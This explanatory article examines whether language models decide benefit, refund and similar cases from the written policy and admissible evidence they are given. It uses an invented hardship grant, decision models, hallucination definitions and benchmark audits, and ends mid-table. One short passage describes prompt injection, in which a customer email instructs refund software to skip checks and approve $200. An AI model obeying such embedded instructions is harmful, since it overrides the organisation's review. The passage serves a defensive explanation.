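# Whether Language Models Decide Cases on the Policy and Evidence They Are Given

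## Deciding a case under a written policy

Organisations use written rules to decide large numbers of individual cases. A benefits office compares an applicant's income with a limit, a shop checks a refund request against its returns policy, a lender applies its credit criteria, and forum moderators remove posts that break the rules. Computers have long handled the parts of this work where the information arrives as numbers in fixed fields. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do more of it because they can read a policy in ordinary prose, along with the letters, payslips and notes in a file, and return a decision.

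The organisation gives the model a written policy for deciding cases. The model must follow this policy regardless of what it learned in training, even if the income limit is oddly low or changed last week. A model trained on thousands of welfare guides has some idea of what a hardship grant usually requires, but it must not decide the case on that basis.

### The parts of the task

Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, audited nine public test sets for deciding cases under a written policy. They described every task as taking a policy P, a question Q and case information C. The model returns an amount, a category, an answer with conditions, or a request for more information.

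The question, Q, is easy to overlook, but changing it can change the correct answers even when the policy and facts stay the same. In ConditionalQA, one of the nine test sets, two items have the same policy on workplace grievances and the same facts about Lucy, an employee who has a meeting coming up with her employer. One item asks who can accompany her and has four correct answers, two of which depend on the employer's HR procedure. The other asks who else can come, apart from a colleague or her union representative, if HR allows it. It has only two correct answers, and neither needs a condition because HR's permission is given in the question.

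C is the case record, which is everything in the file about one case, admissible or not. E is the admissible evidence, the part of C that the policy or the law allows to count. O is the list of outcomes the model may return. Each is either a definite outcome, such as grant or refuse, which settles the case, or an escalation, in which the model asks for more evidence or passes the case to a person.

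A decision to grant or refuse is supported when the policy gives that outcome in every factual situation compatible with the admissible evidence E. Let W(E) be the set of these situations, and let f_P(w) be the outcome that policy P assigns to situation w. Then "grant" is supported if f_P(w) = grant for every w in W(E), and the same goes for "refuse". If some situations in W(E) lead to a grant and others to a refusal, the case is underdetermined, and the model should escalate.

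Some real policies leave the official a choice even when all the facts are known, so Xiao and Cai allow several correct decisions in discretionary tasks. Others set a default for missing proof. In a set of US tax cases that Xiao and Cai examined, the rules treat any exception that nobody has proved as absent, so the point is settled even if the file doesn't mention it. A missing document can support a refusal under such a default, but it leaves the case open under a policy without one. Whether a model should have asked for more information therefore depends on the policy as much as on the file.

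### What may count as evidence

A case record usually holds more than the decision may rest on, and the reasons for leaving material out differ.

Often the policy itself bars a piece of evidence. An office that accepts only payslips, bank statements and official records will set aside a neighbour's letter about how long the applicant has lived in the town. The letter may be truthful, but the office has chosen not to judge whether neighbours are reliable.

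The law can also forbid a ground that the policy never mentions. For instance, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from holding an applicant's race, religion or marital status against them, whatever the lender's own credit policy contains. This information must not affect the decision, even if nobody doubts its accuracy and it might help predict repayment.

Lastly, the evidence may come from a source that doesn't deserve trust. *TrustJev* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company whose software reads customers' emails and may approve one-time refunds of service fees up to $5. Everything else goes to manual review. Under this policy, a request for $200 goes to review even if the email contains an instruction to skip the checks and approve it. Security researchers call such planted instructions prompt injection.

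Whether an item is admissible depends on how it is used. The email in that example is the proper source for the amount the customer wants, but it has no authority over how the company decides. Xu and colleagues also build this separation into the model itself. Similarly, an applicant's marital status may be needed to address a letter correctly and still be forbidden as a reason to refuse a loan. Deleting every sensitive line from the file would be cruder than the rules in most policies and laws, and sometimes unworkable.

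### The hardship grant

An invented case serves as the example throughout. A local office pays a hardship grant under this policy:

- The applicant's monthly income is below 1,800.
- The applicant has lived in the area for at least 12 months.
- The applicant's savings do not exceed 6,000, not counting money set aside for a funeral.
- Only payslips, bank statements and official records may count as evidence.

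With I for monthly income, R for months of residence, S for total savings and F for funeral money, the grant is due exactly when

I < 1,800 and R ≥ 12 and S − F ≤ 6,000.

The applicant's payslip shows pay of 1,650 a month, and the official register shows 14 months at an address in the area. The bank statement shows savings of 6,400, including 900 in a funeral plan. Excluding the funeral plan, counted savings are 5,500, and the grant is due. The permitted outcomes are to grant, refuse, ask for a missing document, or refer the case to a person.

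Total savings exceed the limit in the savings condition, so a careless reader who skips the funeral clause will wrongly refuse, and the refusal will look sensible.

Four variants each change one thing.

| Version | What changes | Outcome | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | Grant | All conditions hold |
| Lower limit | The income limit falls to 1,600 | Refuse | 1,650 is not below 1,600 |
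| Missing proof | The file has no proof of residence | Ask | Residence could be over or under 12 months |
| Conflicting documents | Payslip and bank statement put income on different sides of 1,800 | Refer | Both documents count, and the policy does not rank them |
| Earlier refusal | Someone adds a note that the office refused this applicant before | Grant | No condition concerns earlier refusals |

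In the missing-proof variant, the model should ask for the proof because the hardship policy does not count missing information against the applicant. But missing evidence does not always justify a question. Suppose the proof of residence were missing and the income limit had also fallen to 1,600. The applicant would fail on income however long they had lived there, so every situation in W(E) would lead to refusal and there would be no reason to ask for the register entry.

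The same applies to conflicting evidence. If a payslip shows 1,650 and a bank statement shows 1,700, the conflict doesn't affect the outcome, because both figures are below the limit. If the bank statement shows 1,870, which is above the limit, the outcome depends on which figure is accepted. Requesting a document the office already has won't resolve the conflict, so the case goes to a person with the authority to weigh the two documents.

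The earlier refusal makes no difference to the decision, even if the office's note of it is admissible as an official record. The policy's only criteria are income, residence and savings, and the note proves nothing about any of them.

### Where models already do such work

The clearest recent examples come from public benefits, though in most of them a model does not make the decision. According to Daily Press' *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026), Michigan's health department uses an AI case reader on applications to the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the US food-aid scheme. The tool helps employees review cases line by line before benefits are paid. Staff could check only a relatively small number by hand, and the department's chief operating officer, David Knezek, told state senators that the tool makes it possible to scan every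 case. It flags discrepancies, and eligibility staff remain responsible for all decisions. The tool runs on Google Vertex AI, which hosts generative models and other kinds of machine learning, so the choice of platform alone does not show that a language model reads the files.

Some of the interest is financial. Under a federal law, H.R. 1, states must pay a share of SNAP benefits that depends on their payment error rate. The Brookings Institution, a think tank, has pointed out that this rate does not count wrongful rejections of applicants. A state could lower its error rate while rejecting more people who qualify.

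Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) describes chatbots that answer questions about eligibility for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini model to simplify how people submit information when they start an unemployment claim. Florida's lawmakers included a system to check SNAP eligibility in the state's 2027 budget. Florida's plan is the closest to the hardship-grant task because the system would apply eligibility rules to a particular person.

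Michigan also has an older example of what happens without escalation. In 2013, long before anyone used language models for this work, its unemployment agency automated the review of claims with a program called MiDAS. According to Michigan's critics in Daily Press, MiDAS flagged any discrepancy in the data as fraud, however minor, and gave the claimant ten days to respond. It also averaged a person's income instead of using individual paychecks, which created some of the discrepancies. Within two years, more than 40,000 people faced charges of misrepresentation. The state's Auditor General later reviewed 22,000 cases marked as fraudulent and found no fraud in 93% of them. Many of MiDAS's cases resembled the conflicting-documents variant of the hardship grant, but the program flagged them as fraud instead of escalating them.

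### Decision models

An ordinary language model writes text, so a program that uses one to make a decision has to phrase the case as a prompt and then extract the answer from the reply. A decision model instead receives a fixed list of options and returns a probability for each.

TypeSafe AI introduced the first prominent one, Jev, in September 2026 and markets it as a "System One" model, after the psychologists' name for fast, intuitive thinking. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes how a request works. Each request contains a *state*, which is a piece of text or structured data, and one or more questions about it. A Choice question picks one of up to 255 options. A Score question places the state on a scale of 2 to 10 described levels. A yes/no question, which TypeSafe calls a Noul, returns the probability of yes.

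For the hardship grant, the state would hold the policy and the evidence, and a Choice question would list grant, refuse, ask and refer. Jev might return 0.91, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01 (invented figures), and the office's software would take the largest. Jev also reports a confidence value, which for K options with highest probability p_max is

(K × p_max − 1) / (K − 1).

In the example, the formula gives (4 × 0.91 − 1) / 3 = 0.88. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) explains that the value is 0 when the probability is split evenly among the options and 1 when one option has all of it. The formula measures how concentrated the probabilities are, without referring to the policy or the payslip.

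An office could also ask about each condition in a separate yes/no question within the same request. But Jev answers the questions in a request independently, so its answers may be inconsistent. For example, it could give a low probability to "income is below the limit" and a high one to "grant", and the office would have to notice the conflict itself.

The appeal of decision models is speed and price. Deußer and colleagues sent Jev 346,009 requests for less than $10. Competitors soon followed. On October 22, OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) announced the general availability of a service for "questions with bounded answers". According to Willison's *Release* (2026), it supports the same three question types as Jev. Google's version followed on November 11, and *Gemini Decisions API* (Choi and Yu, 2026) advertised 1,000 questions in a single pass. A community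 index cited in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tracks more than 170 decision models.

Many of these are probably less unusual than the name suggests, because an ordinary language model can do the same job. Deußer and colleagues gave two open models the same questions with a one-token code for each option, such as A or B. They took the probability each model assigned to every code as its next token, discarded the probabilities of all other tokens, and rescaled those of the codes to sum to one. For the typical question, the valid codes held at least 99.7% of the probability before rescaling.

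Jev does best when a decision depends on the gist of a short text. On one large set of film reviews, it classified 96.5% correctly as positive or negative. It averaged 78.6% on a collection of tests of whether a document supports a claim, with supported and unsupported claims weighted equally. This task is closer to checking a payslip against an application. Scores ranged from 59.8% to 90.6% depending on the source of the claims, so an office would want to know which of those sources its own files most resemble.

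A decision model can return only the options on its list, so whoever writes the list makes part of the decision. If the office offered only grant and refuse, the two probabilities would sum to one even when the proof of residence was missing, and the software would take the larger. Adding an option to escalate makes the right answer available, but the model may not choose it. One test that Deußer and colleagues ran has 150 kinds of customer request and an option for requests that fit none of them. Jev picked that option for 77.6% of the requests that belonged there and assigned the rest to one of the 150 kinds. The test involved sorting requests without applying a policy, so the figure does not carry over to benefit claims, but forcing a claim into an option that does not fit would be the same kind of failure.

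A list of outcomes can also be too narrow if it allows only one choice. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested Jev on content moderation, where the possible outcomes were "No rules broken" or exactly one violated rule. From a collection of sentences labelled under 41 of Facebook's hate-speech policies, they had to drop 175 that broke several policies at once.

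A decision model also outputs only numbers, without any justification, according to *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026). An office that owes applicants an explanation therefore has to get one from somewhere else.

### Supported, correct and caused

Suppose a model grants the original hardship application. Someone checking its work could be asking three different things.

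Whether the outcome is supported depends only on the policy, the question and the admissible evidence, and a careful person can settle it by reading the file. In the original case, the outcome is supported.

A decision can be supported by the evidence and still be wrong about the world. If the payslip is a forgery and the applicant really earns 2,100, the grant is a factual mistake even though the evidence supported it, and the remedy is better document checks. Conversely, if a model grants the application in the variant with no proof of residence, and the applicant has in fact lived there for 14 months, the money goes to someone entitled to it, but the decision was still unsupported.

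A model's answer can be supported and true even if the policy and the evidence did not cause it. The model might grant because applicants with low incomes and modest savings usually get grants in the texts it learned from, rather than because of this office's rules. Inspecting that one answer cannot reveal this, so someone has to change an input and run the model again. If the income limit is lowered to 1,600 and the model still grants, the limit did not determine its decision. If adding the note about an earlier refusal changes the grant to a refusal, the note affected the decision when it should not have.

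In the moderation tests, Jev scored about the same with and without the written policies when it was given decided examples, so an evaluator could not tell from those scores alone which run included the policies. When Mazzoni and Failla gave Jev only the written hate-speech policies, it chose the correct outcome for 29.4% of sentences. When they added five similar sentences with the decisions already made on them, the figure rose to 51.6%. They then removed the written policies and replaced the policy names in the examples with arbitrary codes, and Jev scored 52.5%. This last condition was somewhat easier, because Jev had to choose only among the codes in the examples and "No rules broken". It had no policy text to apply, but it could match a sentence to similar ones and copy the code.

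## How an unsupported decision differs from a factual hallucination

If a model grants the hardship application when the file contains no proof of residence, many people would say that it hallucinated. They would be right under some researchers' definitions but not others. Researchers have used "hallucination" to describe translations that ignore the original, false statements about history, and clicks on buttons that don't exist.

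### A source to check against, or the world

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to machine translation research, where it meant output unrelated to the original sentence. Later, *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) divided hallucinations in automatic summaries into two types that are still in use. An intrinsic hallucination distorts information in the document, and an extrinsic one adds information that a reader could not infer from it. A summary of the grant file that gave the applicant's pay as 1,560 instead of 1,650 would contain an intrinsic hallucination. A mention of two children who appear nowhere in the file would be extrinsic, even if the applicant does have two children.

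More than 70% of the single-sentence summaries in that study contained hallucinations. Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations, which add information the source doesn't support, were also factually wrong. This may be why people came to treat unsupported statements and false ones as the same fault.

Chatbots often answer without a source document, and "hallucination" came to cover false statements in general. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes factuality hallucinations, which conflict with knowledge of the world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the prompt. (Researchers also use "faithful" in a different sense, for written reasons that reflect how the model reached its answer.) *LAAF* (2026), a review, defines a hallucination as fluent output without support in the input, the retrieved documents or the world. It does not combine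 the results of the studies it covers into one frequency because they defined the term too differently.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or the prompt, whether or not the output is factually correct. Suppose a document says the latest Summer Olympics were in Cape Town, and a user asks where the 2024 Games took place according to the document. A model that answers "Paris" is factually correct but has hallucinated, because its answer is inconsistent with the document. A model whose training data ended in September 2023 may name Tokyo as the latest host. That answer is out of date, but it isn't a hallucination under this definition because it agrees with the training data. *HalluLens* also redefines "extrinsic" hallucination to mean output inconsistent with the training data, so the term now has two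 meanings in the literature.

*Factual hallucination* most clearly describes a statement that a model presents as fact but that turns out to be false or unfounded when someone checks it against the world. The Cape Town example is closer to the hardship grant, where the supplied policy also takes precedence over what the model learned in training.

### A definition with three parts to fill in

Liu and colleagues try to bring these uses under one definition. In their opening example, a model reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where he lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summarization would call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, but someone who tests general knowledge would accept it.

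To settle such cases, the person running the test has to specify a *reference world*, which fixes what counts as true; a *view*, which is the part of that world available to the model; and a *conflict policy* for sources that disagree. The table lists all three for one of the paper's examples, who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, and for the hardship grant.

| Part | Nobel Prize question | Hardship grant |
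|---|---|---|
| Reference world | The official prize records | The supplied policy and whatever the admissible evidence establishes |
| View | No documents, so the model relies on memory | The policy and the whole case record, including any neighbour's letter |
| Conflict policy | The records override the model's memory | The supplied policy overrides training, only payslips, bank statements and official records count, and neither payslip nor bank statement outranks the other |

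With these in place, each claim in the output is true, false or unknown, and the output is a hallucination if at least one claim is false. For example, a model that names Haruki Murakami has hallucinated, because the records list Jon Fosse.

For the grant, the claim to test is "the grant is due". It is true in the original case and false once the income limit falls to 1,600. It is unknown when the proof of residence is missing, or when the payslip and the bank statement fall on different sides of the limit. Unknown claims don't count as hallucinations, so a model that grants the application without proof of residence passes the test, although it should have asked for the proof.

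A test designer could close this gap by treating "grant" as the claim "the applicant has shown that every condition holds", which is false when the proof is missing. Liu and colleagues leave the extraction of claims to the designer, though they want the designer to distinguish "X is true" from "X is likely true". Whether the same one-word output is a hallucination therefore depends on how the designer paraphrases it, and a decision model that returns 0.91 for "grant" produces no sentence to paraphrase.

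They also do not want to call an error a hallucination if the model has a correct picture of the situation but plans badly, ignores its instructions or sounds certain because training rewarded it for doing so. Suppose the model notes that the file has no proof of residence and grants the application anyway. This would be a failure to follow instructions, because the model's beliefs were right and it disregarded the policy. But the formal definition covers only claims in the output, and a reader cannot tell from the word "grant" alone what caused the decision.

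Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE-Bench*, classify the same behaviour differently. They study agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. They count an action as hallucinated if it is unfaithful to the task instructions, the history of the interaction or what the agent can observe. Breaking a rule in the instructions is enough, so the grant would count as a hallucination. In one of their cases, an agent seeking a colleague's approval to delete some code repositories receives a question outside its task. It replies "1-2 weeks", an estimate that would have no basis in anything the agent has seen even if it happened to be accurate.

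### Judging a choice by what the agent could see

A decision is an action as well as a statement, so another approach is to compare it with the other actions available. In *HalluClear*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) do this for agents that operate apps and websites through the screen. The screen shows such an agent only part of what is going on, and they don't want to blame it for not knowing the rest.

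Let s be what the agent has seen so far, and let π(a | s) be the probability it gives to action a. Let Q(s, a) be the return to expect from taking a and then acting as well as the visible information allows, and let a* be the action with the highest Q. An action a is hallucinated, with tolerance δ, when both

π(a | s) > π(a* | s) and Q(s, a*) − Q(s, a) > δ.

This means the agent prefers an option that is worse than the best available one by more than the tolerance. Nobody can compute the best policy for a real screen, so Jin and colleagues assume that human experts who see only what the agent saw can stand in for that policy. A benefits office can easily arrange this by having an experienced caseworker read the same policy and file as the agent.

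Under this definition, the model is not at fault for accepting an undetectable forgery. If the payslip is forged and nothing in the file indicates this, the caseworker would grant the application too.

The definition works less well when proof is missing. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −2, and asking for the register entry subtracts 0.1 but always settles the matter (all invented figures). If 80% of applicants with this gap in their file turn out to qualify, granting at once is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and asking is worth 0.9. With a tolerance of 0.2, a model that chooses to grant has hallucinated under the definition. If 98% qualify instead, granting at once is worth 0.98 − 0.04 = 0.94, so the same grant becomes the best choice even though the proof is still missing.

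The proof of residence is still missing, though, and the policy has no exception for applicants who probably qualify. A decision made without that proof is unsupported, however many similar applicants turn out to be eligible. If the office added a large penalty for deciding without proof, the two standards would agree, but only because someone had already worked out which decisions lack support.

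### Support and truth vary separately

An outcome is true here if it is the one the policy gives on the real facts. An outcome can be supported but false, as with the forged payslip, or true but unsupported, as with the missing proof of residence, so all four combinations of support and truth occur. The model grants the application in every cell of this table.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | The original file, with genuine documents | The same file, but the payslip is forged and the applicant really earns 2,100 |
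| **Unsupported** | No proof of residence, and the applicant has in fact lived in the area for 14 months | No proof of residence, and the applicant arrived five months ago |

The policy and the file are enough to determine which row a case belongs in. Finding the column would require checking outside the file, for instance by calling the employer. In both bottom-row cases, the model had the same information and did the same thing, so there is no reason to credit it for the one in which the applicant happened to qualify.

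A model can fall in the bottom row without writing anything false. It might explain its grant by saying that monthly pay is 1,650, which is below 1,800, and counted savings are 5,500, which is below 6,000. Both statements are true, but the explanation is faulty because it never mentions residence.

*Not Until the Evidence Says So* (2026) measured the same gap in accident investigation, where official reports often leave the cause undetermined. It gave language models evidence from aircraft accidents, vehicle defects and server outages. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash named the same cause as the reference in 84% of cases. But 91% of its answers presented something as established when the evidence only suggested it, and it declared a cause in 17 of the 41 cases that the official reports had left open. Scoring only whether the model found the right cause would have missed nearly all of these errors.

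Journalists encounter a milder version of this problem when they use chatbots to search documents. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, collected 300 documents on the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States, nearly all of them news articles and legal papers. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM five questions, giving them 10, 100 or 300 documents at a time (ChatGPT accepted no more than 100). Of the 40 responses, 12 (30%) contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for ChatGPT, 40% for Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM, which cites its sources.

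Most of the errors were overconfident interpretations, though a few were fabricated quotations. The tools described an article as written for a general audience without any evidence in the article, and they presented a senator's opinion about TikTok's dangers, given at a hearing, as fact. The error rates are weak evidence about today's models because a single annotator did the coding, the tools date from the summer of 2025, and Hagar and colleagues present their findings as directional.

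Anyone who builds a system to decide cases still benefits from knowing the type of error. If "a neighbour writes that the applicant has lived here for years" becomes "the applicant has lived here for years", the model has dropped the attribution to the neighbour, which was the one detail that made the statement inadmissible.

### Contradicted or left open

A grant can lack support because the policy and the evidence rule it out, or because they don't settle the matter. As before, W(E) is the set of factual situations compatible with the admissible evidence, and f_P(w) is the outcome the policy gives in situation w. A decision with a definite outcome d is *contradicted* if f_P(w) differs from d for every w in W(E), and *left open* if f_P(w) equals d for some w in W(E) but not others.

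Granting the application after the income limit has fallen to 1,600 is a contradicted decision, while granting it without proof of residence is a decision that the policy and evidence leave open. Even a contradicted decision can be true by accident. If the payslip contains a clerical error and the applicant really earns 1,550, they are entitled to the grant.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) found in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* that a scorer that confuses the two can produce badly misleading results. They had a person label 900 answers to general-knowledge questions for factual correctness. Each question came with a short reference answer. They then asked language models to label the same answers, using one prompt that told the models to flag anything the reference did not support and another that told them to flag only contradictions and false specific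 claims.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement with the human labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. With the prompt about support, GPT-5.4 scored between 0.02 and 0.31, depending on which model had written the answers. With the prompt about correctness, it scored between 0.62 and 0.78. Two people labelling a subset of the answers reached 0.81. Nearly all of GPT-5.4's mistakes under the support prompt were answers it flagged but the human had accepted. Many of these answers were correct but included a true detail missing from the short reference. Claude Opus 4.7's scores changed much less, from 0.69–0.74 with the support prompt to 0.71–0.76 with the correctness prompt, so a more capable model does not necessarily apply the criterion the tester intended.

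Requiring support was too strict for general knowledge, but in the grant office the risk is being too lenient. A scorer that checks only for contradictions would pass a grant made without proof of residence, because nothing in the file contradicts the claim that the applicant has lived in the area for a year.

### Many names for one failure

A model makes an *unsupported confident decision* when it gives a definite outcome that policy and admissible evidence do not justify, and does so without expressing doubt or with confidence above a stated threshold. For example, if the office acts automatically on decisions with confidence of 0.85 or more, an unsupported grant at 0.91 counts, but one at 0.60 does not because it goes to a person first.

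Researchers have repeatedly reported this failure but have not settled on a name for it. Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, reports "silent decisions" separately from hallucinations in a simulated credit pipeline. In medicine, *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) uses the term "unsafe premature decisions", and *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) uses "premature judgments". Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, uses "directional overcommitment" for cases where a fact-checking model declares a claim supported or refuted although the right label was "conflicting" or "not enough evidence". *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) uses "premature commitment" for cases where an agent settles on an interpretation before it has gathered or used evidence that would change its course.

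These names are not interchangeable. For example, the "unsafe" rate in *Decide, Ask, or Defer* includes only early decisions that were also incorrect, so it excludes a correct guess on an incomplete file.

Phadke (2025), in *Semantic Geometry for Policy-Constrained Interpretation*, comes closest with "hallucinated approvals", which are confident assertions that the admissible evidence does not support under the governing authority. This definition fits the bottom row of the four-cell table, but the experiment measured the right-hand column. Phadke tested a system on US mortgages and counted an approval as hallucinated if the loan was later repurchased because of defects. The reported rate was zero under all three lending policies, each with 200 decisions in the results table. By this measure, an approval with half the paperwork missing would count as a success if the loan caused no trouble,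 and a careful approval based on a forged payslip could count as a hallucination.

### Is this just ordinary error?

We may not need any of these names. If the reference answer for the missing-proof case is "ask" and the model answers "grant", the error already lowers its ordinary accuracy score.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) provides the theory for this view. It treats hallucinations as one kind of error and divides all plausible outputs into valid ones and errors. Any language model can be used to classify outputs as valid or not, by accepting those to which it gives a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's error rate when generating outputs is at least about twice the rate at which this classifier misjudges validity. Arbitrary facts such as birthdays are hard to classify, so models get them wrong. The proof works for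 any set of errors, so an office could count unsupported grants as errors.

They also explain why models guess. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores an equally good one that admits uncertainty. The same incentive would reward a model for granting applications instead of asking for documents. Xu mentions this as a possible explanation for directional overcommitment but does not test it.

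*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) defines hallucination still more broadly, as any output that differs from the one correct output. Under this definition, an unsupported grant is a hallucination, but so is a subtraction error. The paper includes a theorem that every computable model must hallucinate for some ground truth. The proof constructs a ground truth that differs from the model's output. The hardship policy was not constructed that way, so the theorem sets no minimum error rate for applying it.

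The objection is right about causes. No study described here has found a mechanism specific to unsupported decisions, and Xu, who coined one of the names for this failure, calls it a type of label error.

It is weaker on measurement. Ordinary accuracy counts an unsupported grant as an error only if the reference answer is "ask". Kalai and colleagues' theory doesn't determine which outputs count as errors. Classifying a grant without proof as an error, even when the applicant turns out to qualify, requires the idea of support. A test that uses the eventual truth as its reference answer will mark that same grant as correct.

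The remedies also differ. Bang and colleagues note that declining to answer prevents hallucinations without making a model more knowledgeable, while retrieving documents can supply missing facts. A web search works well for a question about the Nobel Prize. In the grant case, a search might turn up a social media post that shows the applicant moving to the area 14 months ago. The model's belief about the applicant's residence would then be true and well founded, but its decision would still be unsupported because the post is not admissible.

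The right repair also depends on why the decision lacks support. If a register entry is missing, the office needs to ask the applicant for it. If the model overlooked the new income limit, more documents won't help, because everything it needed was already in the file. Xu similarly points out that when evidence conflicts, the model already has both sides and further retrieval adds nothing. The conflicting-documents variant therefore goes to a person. If an error count lumps these cases together, the office can't tell from it which repair to make.

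## Preparing test cases whose answers follow from what the model is shown

A test rewards lucky guesses if its reference answers come from how cases eventually turned out. To avoid this, the test writer has to work out each reference answer using only the policy and evidence the model will receive. Several well-known public tests have some reference answers that don't meet this requirement. Other tests have sound reference answers, but their scorers reject correct responses.

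### Writing a case

The writer should save the full text of the policy with each case, because policies change. SOP-Bench, a test built on industrial operating procedures, includes an account suspected of abusing a referral scheme. The account scores four points for "No Violation" and three for "Misleading Ad Copy", a category that requires closing the account. As Xiao and Cai describe, the original policy was to apply the category with the highest score, so the correct decision was to do nothing, but the reference answer was to close the account. The maintainers then changed the policy to give closure priority but kept the reference answer, so a response that was correct under the original policy is now wrong.

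Next, the writer lists everything the model will receive, including any worked examples in the prompt, and derives the answer only from that list. For example, the writer of the missing-proof variant knows from the register entry in the original case that the applicant has lived in the area for 14 months, but has to set that knowledge aside.

| Part of the test case | Missing-proof variant |
|---|---|
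| Policy | The full hardship policy, in the version with the 1,800 income limit |
| Shown to the model | Payslip (1,650 a month), bank statement (6,400, including 900 for a funeral), the four permitted outcomes |
| Known only to the writer | The applicant has lived in the area for 14 months |
| Reference answer | Ask for proof of residence |
| Reason | Income and savings meet the conditions, but residence could be over or under 12 months |
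| Responses the scorer must reject | "Grant", "refuse", an empty response, and a response that gives the right figures and then grants |

Underdetermined cases like this one need their own label so that the office can report their results separately. It is also harder to decide which replies to accept for them. A model might reply, "Grant, provided the applicant proves 12 months' residence." A caseworker would read this as a reasonable request for evidence, but software that reads only the first word would issue a payment. The writer should decide how to score such replies before seeing any responses.

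The last row of the table is a test of the scorer that takes almost no effort to run. The writer gives the scorer invented responses whose correct marks are obvious, including the reference answer in several formats, and checks that it gives those marks.

### Where public tests get their answers

Programs compute many of the reference answers in public tests. For *RuleArena*, Zhou, Hua and colleagues (2024) wrote scripts that calculate US income tax for randomly generated taxpayers and travel costs under American Airlines' baggage rules for randomly generated passengers. Its 816 problems also include proposed transactions between NBA basketball teams, which people familiar with the league's rules wrote by hand. *OpenExempt* (Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues, 2026) asks which property people who file for bankruptcy can protect from their creditors. Experts encoded the statutes, and a program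 computes the answers to 9,765 problems. To keep the answers clear-cut, the team left out provisions with subjective wording such as "reasonably necessary".

Much of the tax material comes from SARA, the Statutory Reasoning Assessment. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) describes it as nine edited sections of the US tax code with 376 handwritten cases. *LegalBench* (2023) uses SARA for two of its 162 legal tasks. One is to calculate how much tax somebody owes, and the other is to decide whether a statement about somebody's tax follows from the law.

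*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) includes the SARA cases among its 6,232 tasks on tax, baggage fees, immigration and housing. Each task comes with a reference program in Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. The immigration cases come from published appeal decisions, whose analysis sections strongly suggest the outcome. To avoid giving the answer away, the researchers had a language model write an account of the facts alone, which people then revised.

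Dou and colleagues label these appeals "accepted" both when they are approved outright and when the case goes back to the original office, typically because evidence is missing or the office made a procedural error. That makes sense for an appeal, but a grant office using the same labels would count a request for more documents as a grant.

In other tests, people wrote the answers. *ConditionalQA* (Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov, 2021) collected questions from people in the UK about government policies. An answer can depend on conditions, such as that a widow can get help with funeral costs if she is arranging the funeral in the UK. Annotators created further cases by moving one such condition into the facts, so that the answer might no longer depend on it. A grant office could do the same by adding the register entry to the missing-proof variant.

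*Interpretation of Natural Language Rules in Conversational Machine Reading* (Saeidi, Bartolo and colleagues, 2018) introduced ShARC, a test in which a model answers a question about a rule with yes, no or "irrelevant", or asks a follow-up question. Of these tests, it comes closest to giving the model the grant office's option of asking for a document. People don't always agree on when to ask. On a sample of 200 rules, three annotators reached 72.3% agreement on whether the right response was yes, no or a follow-up question.

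*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo et al., 2025) presents PolicyGuardBench, which pairs policies with logs of what an AI agent did on a website. The tested model has to judge whether the agent broke the policy. A language model produced most of the roughly 60,000 labels by imitating human annotators. People who relabelled 287 of the pairs agreed with the existing labels 89.8% of the time.

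Researchers who reuse a test sometimes drop the questions that its documents cannot answer, although a grant office would care about those cases. *KGCaRe* (2026), for example, removed 14 such questions when it evaluated a question-answering system on ConditionalQA's 285 development questions.

### The BAR audit

In November 2026, Xiao and Cai published BAR (Benchmark Audit and Revision), which covers these seven tests and two others, WorkArena++ and TheAgentCompany, in which agents do office tasks. They traced reference answers to the policies, reran the programs, searched for identical inputs with different answers, and ran the scorers on invented responses.

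The audit shows that particular faults exist, but not how common they are across such tests. Xiao and Cai chose tests whose data and code they could inspect. Some of their checks covered every record, and others covered only selected cases. They used language models to help read the policies, and no lawyers or tax experts reviewed the results. Some suspected errors turned out not to be errors. In one ConditionalQA case, they considered changing the answer from "yes" to "no" because a court had to appoint the person in question, but kept "yes" because the court could still do so.

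They also measured how much some of the faults affect scores, using one response per case from Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, OpenAI's GPT6 Luna and Google's Gemma 4 31B. They scored the same saved responses before and after each correction, so any change in the score comes from the correction. The ranking of the models is less reliable, because it could change if the models answered again.

### Reference answers that break the policy

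The clearest wrong reference answers are in RuleArena's tax problems. Line 22 of the tax form tells the taxpayer to subtract credits from tax and adds, "If zero or less, enter -0-". These credits can cancel the tax on that line but cannot take it below zero. RuleArena's program leaves out this instruction. In one case, the calculation goes as follows, in dollars:

| Step | Released program | Following the form |
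|---|---|---|
| Tax before credits | 7,102 | 7,102 |
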